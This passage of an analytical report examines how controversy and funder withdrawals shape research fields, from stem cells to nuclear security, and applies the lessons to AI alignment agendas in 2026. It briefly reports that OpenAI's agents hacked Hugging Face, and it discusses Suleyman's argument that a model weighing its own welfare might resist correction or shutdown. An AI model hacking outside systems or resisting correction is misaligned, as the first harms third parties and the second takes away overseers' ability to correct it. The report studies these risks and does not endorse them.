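| Stanford Internet Observatory, 2024 | Topic | Stanford | Election tracking | Child safety research, a journal and a conference | Not resumed at Stanford | Moderate, since money was also running out |
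| FTX, 2022 | Donor | Nobody chose to; the donor went bankrupt | Promised grants | Groups with other donors | Quick for some groups, unknown for individuals | Strong for institutions, weak for individuals |
| Good Ventures, 2024 | Topic and association | Good Ventures | Several small subjects | Most AI safety funding | 15 months for digital minds research | Strong that it left, disputed as to why |
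| Government AI institutes, 2025 | Topic | The British and US governments | Work on bias and fairness | Security testing, and alignment in Britain | Not resumed | Strong for official priorities, weak for research done |

A funder or government chose to withdraw support in only five of the eleven episodes. Universities, an academy, a launch company and a city council made the decisions in four others, so funders' fear is only part of the explanation.

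### Why a program became a target

The most controversial research was lost first at Stanford but not at Good Ventures. Stanford ended the election tracking that critics had attacked and kept the child safety work. Good Ventures dropped shrimp welfare but kept funding work on AI catastrophe, even though that funding had brought far more hostile press.

Moskovitz said he had cut subjects that combined "low conviction" with "highest pain potential". Other funders made similar choices, dropping controversial work when they had little to lose by giving it up. Gun research, Kinsey's interviews and the subjects that Good Ventures left were all small items in their funders' budgets, and in each case the funder was protecting something much larger. When the White House tried to close NOAA's whole research office, the office had enough defenders in Congress to survive.

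This pattern may arise partly because large funders pay for many small programs, so any single program they drop will probably be small. A proper test would compare the dropped programs with equally controversial ones that the same funders kept. Only Good Ventures has said enough about its reasons to allow even a rough comparison.

Some programs may also have been lost because their science was weak. Kinsey's reliance on volunteers worried the Rockefeller Foundation and gave his critics a respectable argument. But the NIH's director had every grant on the 2003 list reviewed and found them all sound, and some of the researchers dropped studies anyway. Critics also search hardest for flaws in research they already dislike, so a program's known flaws may partly result from the controversy.

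Research that needs a visible field experiment is unusually easy to block. Opponents of Harvard's balloon and Alameda's sprayer had a specific place and date to object to, and someone who could refuse permission, whereas nobody needs a city's consent to run a climate model. But the CDC's gun studies relied on interviews and records, and they stopped too. The need for fieldwork therefore helps explain which methods disappear from a controversial field, but not which fields lose their funding.

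Legal costs probably mattered at Stanford, but the University of Washington faced similar attacks and continued its misinformation research. Lawsuits against researchers were not a comparable factor in the other episodes, so legal costs explain very few of them.

### Why some programs survived a cut

Depending on a single funder is dangerous. Tham (2020) studied laboratories whose NIH grants were interrupted while they waited for renewal. Over the two years around the interruption, these laboratories cut spending by more than 20 percent in an average month and by more than 90 percent at the lowest point. Most of the cuts were to pay, and laboratories with other grants cut less.

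The Kinsey Institute survived losing its main funder, as Indiana University continued to support it. Lightcone survived losing two of its three largest funders, and it could ask thousands of readers for money. Relying on one funder seems to matter less than whether someone else is willing to pay before the staff leave. MIT's Center for Civic Media closed because its director resigned in protest, even though it had not lost a funder.

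Programs that rely on junior staff and grant-paid salaries are easier to cut. Stanford could let Renée DiResta's contract expire, while Kate Starbird, a professor at the University of Washington, kept her post. At Harvard, tenure protected Martin Nowak's job but not his program. The consciousness center at Sussex employed grant-funded postdocs and doctoral students, but it had a new funder before it dropped the Sackler name.

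Relabeling helped when critics were searching for particular words. Many researchers on the 2003 list removed "red flag" terms and kept applying to the NIH. Relabeling offers less protection when a funder objects to the purpose of the work, as the National Science Foundation did with misinformation research in 2025. A program can also survive without a new name, as Kinsey's institute did.

None of these explanations fits every case. Together, the cases suggest that a program becomes a target when it is controversial and easy to give up, and that it survives if it can quickly find another funder. The claim about survival is also supported by a study that provides much better evidence than any of the eight cases.

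### Stem cell research after 2001

In 1998 James Thomson's laboratory in Wisconsin was the first to isolate human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Scientists get these cells from embryos, so many religious conservatives opposed the research. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal money for studies of cell lines that already existed, but not for creating or studying new ones. He placed no limits on private or state money.

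Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how this affected American research. They counted the later papers that cited 16 of the most important early papers on human embryonic stem cells, to measure how much work built on them. For comparison, they did the same with 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. American researchers had also pioneered that field in 1998, and no policy restricted it.

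They then used difference-in-differences to compare citations by American and foreign authors in each field, before and after 2001. If biology was just spreading to other countries, the American share should have fallen by a similar amount in both fields. Any extra fall in stem cell research was their estimate of the policy's effect.

The losses were largest in 2002 and 2003, when American work building on the stem cell papers was about 59 percent below the level predicted from the comparison. From 2004 to 2007 the shortfall was 29 percent, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically detectable, so the field took about six years to recover.

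Over the whole period after the policy, output fell by about 33 percent at the 25 leading American universities and 46 percent at other American institutions. The leading universities recovered almost completely after 2003, but the others recovered only partly. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001, but the policy showed no effect on it after that.

Furman and colleagues think the leading universities recovered because they could raise private money. Harvard opened a stem cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million in donor support by 2006. Its researchers kept this work physically separate from anything the federal government paid for, and several ran two laboratories. State governments promised money too, but the first state research grants came only in December 2005, after the recovery had begun.

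This supports the idea that whether a program survives depends on having a second funder. But the leading universities had other advantages, including better-known scientists and more administrators to handle the rules, and the study can't separate the effects of these from the effect of the money.

The size of the loss is less certain than the pattern. American output had already fallen by about half in 2001, although Bush announced the policy only in August and papers take months to appear. Furman and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the NIH stopped considering stem cell proposals it had invited. If they are right, much of the early damage was a chilling effect. When they compared the field with research on adult and animal stem cells, the American shortfall appeared only in 2002 and 2003. They distrust this comparison because researchers could move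 between the two kinds of work. But if researchers had moved into adult and animal stem cells, the gap should have looked bigger. The main estimate may therefore overstate the loss, or the controversy may have hurt other stem cell research too.

Embryonic stem cell research was also well placed to recover because it was small and fashionable, it promised treatments for common diseases, and private donors were willing to give about as much as the government. A larger field couldn't count on donors to match government funding. Harvey Fineberg, a former president of the Moore Foundation, told Physics Today that philanthropies can "fill gaps, not gulfs". Foundations and other nonprofits supplied about 15 percent of the money for basic and applied research at American universities and nonprofit institutes in 2023, according to the magazine's *Philanthropies selectively mitigate damage from lost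 federal science funding*.

### The price of changing direction

Researchers who lose funding for one subject can in principle move to another. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates how much money that takes. Scientists applying to the NIH usually propose their own topics, but the agency sometimes chooses a topic, sets money aside for it, and invites applications. Myers looked at which scientists responded to 453 such calls from 2006 to 2009.

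Myers measured how much a scientist would have to change research direction by using software that compares the scientific terms in two documents and gives extra weight to rare shared terms. A call that closely resembled a scientist's earlier papers required little change. Myers then estimated how much this similarity and the money each affected the decision to apply, allowing for the number of likely competitors.

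According to the online appendix by Myers, moving one standard deviation away from past work discouraged scientists as much as a fourfold increase in expected funding attracted them. An early version of the study, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that it would take an extra $1 million a year to induce such a move. The shift is small. For a virologist who has tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, one of the appendix's examples, it is roughly the difference between testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys next and testing one against a monkey relative of HIV.

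Scientists are reluctant to change subjects partly because a single instrument can cost more than $100,000. They also know their own subject best and often prefer it. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) emphasized that money attracted applicants, but similarity to their existing work mattered much more.

These results help explain why half of the researchers on the 2003 list changed the words in their proposals, which took almost no effort, but only 7 percent reframed their studies. The results also suggest that controversy changes what a field studies mostly through people leaving and newcomers choosing something else. Getting an established scientist to change topics takes a lot of money. A doctoral student with no publications has much less to give up, although Myers studied people who already had a research record.

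Myers measured how scientists respond to a new offer when they can still apply for ordinary grants. Someone who has just lost their only grant may change direction for much less money. NIH staff also said they often used these calls to fill neglected areas, which scientists may have been avoiding for other reasons. For both reasons, moving to a popular subject could take less money than the estimate implies. Redirection also isn't always wasteful, because the calls tended to attract more productive scientists, whose extra output may have more than covered the cost.

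### The MacArthur Foundation leaves nuclear security

Judging how much harm a controversy does requires knowing what happens when a large funder leaves without one, as the MacArthur Foundation did when it left the nuclear field. The foundation had funded research and advocacy on nuclear weapons for more than three decades. From 2014 to 2020 its grants averaged about $15 million a year, about a third of the roughly $47 million a year that the field received from all private donors, according to Toma (2022), *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*.

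At the end of 2020, MacArthur decided to leave nuclear security, which it had funded as one of its "Big Bets", large programs with an end date. It had hired the consultancy ORS Impact to assess the program's results. Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding* reported that the consultants found no "clear line of sight" from the grants to the program's longer-term goals. Grantees objected that arms control takes decades. Nobody had accused them of anything, and the foundation continued to praise their work.

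The foundation also withdrew gradually, giving grantees three years' notice, which few organizations get when they lose a funder over a controversy. In February 2021 it told grantees it was leaving, then spent about $30 million more over three years, including $12.8 million in flexible support for ten "anchor" organizations. It made its last payments at the end of 2023, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*.

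The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) draws on 62 interviews with grantees, other funders and experts, conducted between December 2022 and July 2024. All ten anchor organizations had tried to raise new money, but just under half had found any, and most were worried about continuing their work as before. A few grantees in another part of the program said that women and people of color who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and bad working conditions.

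That last observation fits the evidence on junior staff, but it comes from only a few people. The evaluation ended about seven months after the final payments, too early to see which organizations would close. Grantees may also have been polite because the foundation was paying for the evaluation and some hoped the foundation would resume funding.

As in stem cell research, the effect depended on who else was funding the work. Toma said that groups with few other major funders were especially exposed. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation was in a better position, and its director, John Tierney, told Inside Philanthropy that it was "very stable". Toma expected a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain", but also calculated that the whole field would be short by only about $5 million a year after 2023, because Longview Philanthropy planned to give about $10 million. Both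 could be true if the new money went to different people. But Toma was arguing for more funding, and nobody seems to have counted how many experts left.

Some money has since come back. In 2025, Carnegie Corporation of New York announced a consortium of funders for reducing nuclear dangers. A later round of grants gave 20 organizations between $300,000 and $800,000 each, eight of them through the consortium's call for proposals. The projects include training for new nuclear specialists and research on how AI and space technology affect nuclear risks. The field may therefore recover much of its budget but study somewhat different questions because of what funders chose to support, without any scandal.

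The Hewlett Foundation ended its nuclear program before MacArthur did. It made its last grants in 2014, after seven years, according to ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015). A small field with a few large donors will lose one from time to time, regardless of what anyone thinks of its research.

If only about half of the anchor organizations could find any new money after a funder left on friendly terms with three years' notice, some of the losses after an unfriendly exit would have happened without the controversy. Controversy probably adds to the losses by shortening the notice and frightening off replacement funders. Nobody has measured how much it adds. Doing so would require comparing similar programs that lost a similar share of their money for different reasons.

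### Unwritten proposals and famous cases

Nobody keeps a record of proposals that researchers never wrote. The CDC's files can show which gun studies it funded after 1996, but not which ones people abandoned because they expected a refusal. Surveys are the usual substitute, but they depend on people remembering their own motives accurately. Good Science Project's *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding* argues that too many studies of science funding rely on citations or patents, and calls for detailed records of scientists' careers. Such records would at least show who left a field, though not what they would have studied.

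The eight cases are also a biased sample, because they became well known through dramatic events such as a lawsuit, an arrest or a bankruptcy. A university that continued a program despite an angry campaign would rarely make the news, and neither would a foundation that quietly let a grant expire. The cases therefore can't show how often controversy ends a program. They probably make closures look more common than they are, and quiet withdrawals less common.

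Starting from a complete list of affected grants, such as those the NIH cancelled in 2025, would avoid some of this bias. Ginexi (2026) told a House committee in *Written Testimony* that the cancellations had affected 383 clinical trials with more than 74,000 patients by late 2025. Most of the cancelled grants received no publicity. Researchers could follow everyone who held one, and people whose similar grants the NIH did not cancel, to see who kept working on the same questions. They would still miss anyone who saw the cuts and never applied.

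Programs were usually lost for several reasons at once, as Stanford's observatory and Harvard's balloon project were. The explanations also tend to occur together, because a small program is more likely to have a single funder, junior staff and few powerful defenders. Seven explanations that may or may not apply give 128 possible combinations, and the table has only eleven episodes, so no statistical method could separate the explanations.

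Furman and colleagues could learn more because they had a policy with a clear date, a similar field that the policy didn't affect, and several years of papers from before and after it. The National Science Foundation's decision to stop funding misinformation research also has a clear date, April 2025, and a neighboring subject, such as the psychology of memory, might serve as the comparison. But stem cell research reached its lowest point two years after Bush's announcement and took four more to recover, so a study of misinformation research would need papers from well into the 2030s to show whether the field had recovered.

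## What the same pressure does to AI alignment research

Nobody has done for AI alignment what Furman and colleagues did for stem cell research. Most of the large changes in the field's funding are recent, and grant records don't show what people stopped studying. The best guide for now is a model from the philosophy of science, which explains how money can change a field even if no researcher changes their mind or takes a bribe.

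### How funding changes a field without corrupting anyone

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) argues that a company can bias a whole field without corrupting any of its researchers, as long as they already use different methods and the field rewards merit.

Suppose some researchers use methods that tend to make a company's product look good, and the company funds them without interfering in their work. They run more studies, publish more, get better jobs and train more students, who learn the same methods. The other researchers keep their own methods but become a smaller part of the field. This process is called *industrial selection*.

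Holman and Bruner's example is a group of heart drugs. People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. Many researchers tested these drugs by counting extra beats, because a study that counts deaths needs far more patients. They sincerely believed in this method, and by their measure the drugs worked, so a drug company could simply fund these researchers.

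The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial finally counted deaths, in patients whose extra heartbeats the drugs had already suppressed. Two of the drugs more than doubled the death rate. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking them had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (Journal Watch, 1991).

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018), which Bruner co-wrote, points out that the favored methods don't have to be bad ones. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) applies the idea to technology companies and adds that a company can also draw attention away from its own product by funding real and even important research on other causes of a harm. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) offers some evidence of this kind of bias in a neighboring field, finding that studies with industry ties differed from others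 in the topics they covered.

Unlike a drug company, a donor who fears controversy may not care what the researchers conclude. But the process works in much the same way, because researchers who study uncontroversial subjects get more money and train more of the next generation.

### An illustration with two agendas

In a hypothetical example, two alignment agendas of equal merit, one quiet and one exposed to controversy, each start with $50 million a year. Funders renew 95 percent of the quiet agenda's money each year but 80 percent of the exposed agenda's. After *t* years, the quiet agenda receives 50 × 0.95^t million dollars a year and the exposed one receives 50 × 0.80^t million.

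| | Start | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet agenda | $50.0 million | $38.7 million | $29.9 million |
| Exposed agenda | $50.0 million | $16.4 million | $5.4 million |
| Exposed agenda's share | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Exposed agenda with a tolerant donor | $50.0 million | $27.5 million | $17.7 million |
| Its share with that donor | 50% | 42% | 37% |

In this example, the exposed agenda's budget shrinks faster than the quiet agenda's and halves relative to it about every four years. This happens without any funder deciding to end the exposed agenda.

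The last two rows show the case where a tolerant donor supplies half of the exposed agenda's money at the start and renews it at 95 percent. The agenda's share then never falls below a third. But after ten years that donor is paying for about 85 percent of the work, so the agenda survives by depending on one funder.

The example assumes that renewal rates stay fixed, no new money arrives, lost money leaves the field, and researchers can't relabel the exposed agenda. If each agenda also attracted $5 million of new money every year, the exposed one would have about 28 percent of the funding after ten years instead of 15. If relabeling raised its renewal rate to 90 percent, it would have about 37 percent. If funders moved all the lost money to the quiet agenda, keeping the total constant, the exposed agenda's share would fall to about 5 percent.

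General growth in funding doesn't help. If every agenda's budget doubles, the shares stay the same.

Real funders also leave more suddenly than this. Good Ventures dropped several subjects at once and reopened some of them 15 months later. Money is also an imperfect measure of research, since a theorist needs little more than a salary while other researchers need expensive computing. Nobody has measured the actual renewal rates of alignment agendas. Public grant lists would allow a rough estimate, but they leave out some private grants.

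### Political attacks in 2026

In September 2026, after several leading figures in AI called for slower development, the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism by name. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", as Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. Trump's adviser David Sacks complained of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of organizations linked to the movement. Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax.

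Some of this was guilt by association, based on views that have no bearing on whether an interpretability method works. Forlini (2026) noted in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that hostile social media posts used some members' views on open borders and gender to discredit the movement.

Journalists on the right also examined who was funding groups that warn about AI. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reported that allies of the AI company Anthropic were backing such groups. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article in the Stanford Review, a conservative student publication, Wang (2026) accused a network of political committees, philanthropies and research nonprofits of a premeditated effort to win public support for a slowdown.

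People who share a concern and a few donors will often say similar things without coordinating. But *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported that AI safety donors were also spending on the 2026 elections. If one donor pays for both research and campaigns, opponents of the campaigns have a reason to attack the research. In the 1990s, the NRA treated gun researchers as campaigners on less evidence.

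Members of Congress have asked for investigations, but so far not of AI safety research groups. In July 2026, six House members asked the Justice Department to look into foreign-linked nonprofits that try to influence American AI policy. Their letter (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026) is mainly about opposition to data centers and names no AI safety research group. But they also asked whether groups that campaign on AI export controls should register as foreign agents, and some AI safety groups work on export controls.

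### Subpoenas and a lawsuit

In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The subpoenas were part of the company's legal fight with Elon Musk. The nonprofits called them overly broad and a form of intimidation.

OpenAI's Jason Kwon said the company wanted to uncover conflicts of interest and ties to competitors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. He said one subpoena recipient, the advocacy group Encode, had sided with Musk early on. That would explain questions about Musk's money, but it doesn't so easily explain what OpenAI asked Tyler Johnston, founder of a small watchdog called The Midas Project. Johnston told an interviewer that OpenAI had asked about "every congressional office that we spoke to", Futurism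 reported.

These demands can be costly for a group with a handful of staff, whatever the company intended. The groups in these reports do advocacy rather than technical alignment research, so any chilling effect is probably strongest among people who publicly criticize companies.

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

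No research group is a defendant in the lawsuit, but it may have made company lawyers more nervous about joint safety projects, such as shared tests or a common standard for when to stop training a model. This is an inference; nobody has reported a project that ended because of the lawsuit.

### Has any money left?

There is no sign yet that these attacks have reduced total funding. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety and related work in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. It made these commitments before the September attacks, so they don't show how donors responded to them.

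The attacks may not have persuaded the public either. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and suggests that hostility to AI grew after the campaign began. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, which could also explain much of the worry.

Large new donations may be coming. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, cites an estimate that planned share listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If the new donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give away nearly $40 billion across all causes.

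More money from AI company shares would not necessarily make the field more independent. Stan (2026) observes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies would come to depend on those companies' share prices. A fall in AI stocks could cut many donors' budgets at once, even if their views differed.

### Companies and their brands

AI companies pay for much alignment research directly, and they have brands to protect. Interpretability and model testing can help a company improve its products and reassure customers. A company has much less reason to fund a study of whether it should stop building larger models. The research on social media suggests that such incentives affect which topics get studied, but nobody has published a similar measurement for alignment.

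The OpenAI Foundation, one of the largest new funders, is also closely tied to a company. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that the foundation owns 26 percent of OpenAI and that their boards largely overlap. Coefficient Giving is more independent, although Smith describes it as a favorite of Anthropic executives. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation."

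The companies disagree most openly about whether to protect AI models themselves. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models, according to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026). The ban took effect in November and covers only extreme cases, not ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status.

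Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) reports that he has also called protecting their welfare "very dangerous". His reason is that telling models during training that their welfare matters will make them very hard to control.

Even people who think AI systems might suffer have reason to take Suleyman's warning about control seriously. A model that placed great weight on its own interests might resist correction or shutdown. Researchers could test this prediction by training similar models with and without statements about their welfare, then comparing how readily each accepts correction. His objection also applies to what developers tell their models, so it is not a reason to avoid studying whether models have interests. Someone who wanted to show that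 they have none would need the same research.

The dispute probably makes digital minds research both safer and riskier to fund. Anthropic, a leading company, now treats the subject as respectable, which should reassure some donors. But Anthropic is also a political target, and a donor who pays for this research may now seem to be taking sides in its dispute with Microsoft.

### How exposed each agenda is

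The funder names in this table come from public announcements and funding lists. The ratings for exposure and relabeling are judgments based on the earlier cases.

| Agenda | Exposure | Documented payers | Relabeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital minds | High | Longview, Macroscopic, Astera; Good Ventures open to it since 2025 | Possible, as consciousness science |
| Agent foundations | Medium, mostly by association | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Easy, as mathematics |
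| Macrostrategy | Medium | Good Ventures, case by case | Easy, as policy or economics |
| Pausing AI | Very high | Jaan Tallinn | Hard |
| Criticism of AI companies | High | No major funder lists it as a priority | Hard |
| Fairness | High in the US government, low among foundations | A group of ten foundations | Hard with the current US government |
| Interpretability | Low | AI companies, Schmidt Sciences | Rarely needed |
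| Model evaluations | Low to medium | Governments, AI companies, Coefficient Giving | Easy, as security testing |

Digital minds research has recovered better than one might have expected in 2024. In 2025, a consortium coordinated by Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, issued the first large funding call for work on AI consciousness and moral status, according to *Digital Minds in 2025*. Successful applicants could get one or two years' salary, according to Longview's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience*. One of the three funders, the Navigation Fund, later passed its part of the work to the Astera Institute. Jed McCaleb founded both, so the transfer did not add a donor.

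Longview ran another funding round in 2026 for much the same research as before, but with somewhat more specific technical questions (*New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview*, 2026). Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2026) offered project grants and research and career development fellowships. The subject has also become less embarrassing for companies. Google fired the engineer Blake Lemoine in 2022 after he claimed that one of its chatbots was sentient, but in 2025 Google researchers organized a conference on AI consciousness. The agenda still relies on a few rich people who know each other's views, so another scandal could affect several of them at once.

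**Agent foundations**, the mathematical theory of idealized decision-makers, rarely offends anyone, but many of its researchers belong to the rationalist community, which Good Ventures no longer funds. Coefficient Giving does fund difficult theory by people outside that community. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organization under Geoffrey Irving that will do "rigorous alignment research", and $10 million to help the Fields medalist Jacob Tsimerman start an institute that encourages mathematicians to work on AI safety. The $10 million grant took 12 days from the first conversation.

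It is unclear whether either organization will work on agent foundations. If one does, the agenda may survive under new names and with different people. If neither does, they could draw away the mathematically gifted students the agenda needs. Donors had already lost interest in it for scientific reasons, so controversy could explain only part of any further decline.

**Macrostrategy** is the study of humanity's long-term prospects, and its researchers can easily describe parts of it as policy or economics. Coefficient Giving renewed its support for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, with $68 million over three years, and Epoch is adding programs on the economics of AI. Coefficient Giving also has its own team working out what to do if AI transforms society within a few years. A funder's in-house research is secure as long as the funder supports it, but the staff may find it awkward to conclude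 that their employer has the wrong priorities.

**Work on pausing AI** has the most powerful opponents. Manifund lists speed limits, veto committees and off-switches for AI among Tallinn's stated priorities, and its list shows no other large funder with such a program. Renaming the work would help little, because opponents object to its goal, as the National Science Foundation did with misinformation research. The agenda has some unexpected allies. Forlini reports that Altman and Amodei both issued loud warnings about AI in September 2026, just before Trump rejected an international slowdown. Without Tallinn's funding, the agenda would probably lose much of its research as well as its campaigns.

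**Criticism of AI companies** carries the clearest legal risk, since critics have already received subpoenas. Future donors whose wealth is in AI shares may also be reluctant to fund it. Companies do accept some outside scrutiny. OpenAI invited Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Coefficient Giving helped to start, to analyze the Hugging Face attack, and Coefficient Giving later awarded Redwood more than $70 million over two years. Such invited work is valuable, but groups that companies let in will probably survive more often than groups that question former employees without permission.

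**Fairness research** has lost its place in the American government's AI standards work, but it can turn to donors with little connection to effective altruism. In May 2026 a fund organized through the Ford Foundation with nine other foundations announced more than $18 million in grants for AI that serves the public (Cummings 2026, *Humanity AI's $18M Pooled Fund Just Reshaped AI Philanthropy*). Only some of that is likely to go to fairness research, and even the full amount is less than 2 percent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety this year.

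**Interpretability** is the closest real equivalent to the quiet agenda in the illustration. When nobody objects to an agenda, it can grow faster than its results justify. Companies and donors with broader scientific interests fund interpretability, and the US government's AI consortium still asks for it. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, offered grants of $300,000 to $1 million for ways to detect and steer deceptive behavior in language models, according to Ohio State University's *Schmidt Sciences & Coefficient Giving*.

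**Model evaluations** also have many funders, and governments have shown that they can describe the work as security. The main weakness is that evaluators often need a company's permission to test its newest model. Evaluations could also become more exposed to controversy if campaigners for an AI slowdown start to rely on the findings, just as the CDC's gun studies became a target because their results were useful to one side.

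### The case for letting controversy select

Some people think this kind of selection helps, because AI safety depends on politicians, scientists and companies taking it seriously, and a few strange projects can damage the reputation of everyone else's work. Moskovitz worried that digital minds research would make people think of *Terminator*. A field that avoids such distractions might attract more money in total, so even its less favored agendas could end up with bigger budgets.

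The argument is also about quality. Funders have to reject most applicants, and some controversial programs may have survived mainly because a rich donor enjoyed unusual ideas. Hostile critics can find real flaws, as they did in Kinsey's sampling. Work may also be unimportant if the researchers doing it can't explain its value to a skeptical outsider.

The claim about credibility is plausible but hard to confirm. Good Ventures stopped funding work on digital minds and the rationalist community in 2024, and the administration still attacked the movement two years later. The attacks were mostly about AI catastrophe, and donors could not have stopped funding work on that without abandoning the field's purpose. Nobody can check whether the attacks would have been worse without the earlier cuts.

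Controversy is a poor test of quality because it depends on how a subject sounds to people who haven't read the research. The NIH found every grant on the 2003 list scientifically sound, but researchers still gave up some of the studies. Peer review, replication and honest evaluation of past grants would remove weak work more accurately.

AI safety itself once seemed a strange subject to fund. Berger told Smith that ten years ago people found Coefficient Giving's interest in AI risk "really weird". A funder that avoided strange subjects then would have missed it. This example shows that excluding all such subjects can mean missing very important work. It doesn't show that most of them are worth funding, and the failures are easy to forget. Berger accepts that weirdness is a drawback but still considers funding such work a "very natural and healthy role for philanthropy".

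*The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) argues that when funding makes a research community more uniform, its members are more likely to share blind spots that a more diverse community would correct. In the heart drug case, the researchers who counted beats could have kept going for years without finding their mistake. People using a different method found it, in a trial that a public agency paid for.

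The argument for selection is therefore strongest for a single donor deciding which work to be associated with, and weaker for a field that gets half its money from one donor, because other funders may be unable to pay for the work that donor avoids.

### Would more donors help?

Holman and Bruner found that independent funding can make industrial selection worse unless it comes with additional restrictions. The usual remedy of finding more donors may therefore not be enough, although the illustration shows why one tolerant donor can make a large difference. A new funder who rewards past success will mostly choose researchers whom earlier funders made successful. In the illustration, a donor who arrived in year ten and gave to each agenda in proportion to its size would leave the exposed agenda at 15 percent. To raise that share, the donor would have to reserve money for good work that others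 had dropped.

New donors may also take advice from the same people. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers*, which is unfriendly to the movement, predicts that newly rich AI employees will turn to a small group of advisers such as Coefficient Giving and Longview. If so, many donors could share the same blind spots.

The field also has too few people to judge proposals. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, when Coefficient Giving hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually sit unspent for another year. Busy staff have good reason to prefer projects that are easy to explain, which would put controversial projects at a disadvantage even if no donor had asked staff to avoid controversy.

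### Regranting and endowments

Regranting lets a donor hand the choice of projects to other people. On Manifund, individual regrantors make their own decisions and everything is public. Manifund distributed about $6 million through 234 grants in 2025, an average of roughly $26,000 each. Grants of that size suit independent researchers, who have few other sources of funding, but they would not replace a lost institute.

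Regranting can bring in different judgments, but it doesn't protect the donor from blame. Critics hold the original donor responsible no matter who made the decisions in between, as Moskovitz learned when people in San Francisco blamed him for a grantee's later support of Chesa Boudin. Hiding the source of the money would be worse, as MIT learned after concealing donations from Epstein.

An endowment is a large gift that the donor can't take back, so it protects researchers if the donor later changes their mind. Regranting doesn't do this if the donor can decline to refill the budget. Habryka argued that an endowment from Good Ventures would have made AI safety funding more diverse, even though critics would still have blamed the foundation for the results. Moskovitz was sympathetic and said he might return to the idea if the field could not find other donors.

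Endowments are expensive, though. A fund that spends 4 percent of its assets a year needs $25 million to supply $1 million annually. Coefficient Giving thinks that money now is worth more to AI safety groups than money in two years, so a permanent fund suits the field badly. A fund that spent everything over ten years would need only about $10 million for the same annual budget. Neither kind of fund would help a group much if its donor fell into disrepute. The National Academy of Sciences, for example, froze its own Sackler endowment.

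Longer notice would cost much less. The MacArthur Foundation gave its nuclear grantees three years' notice, though many still struggled to replace its money. A donor who leaves because of controversy will find it harder to accept three more years of being linked to the work. But even six months of salary and a public list of the subjects it was leaving would give other donors a chance to keep the researchers together.
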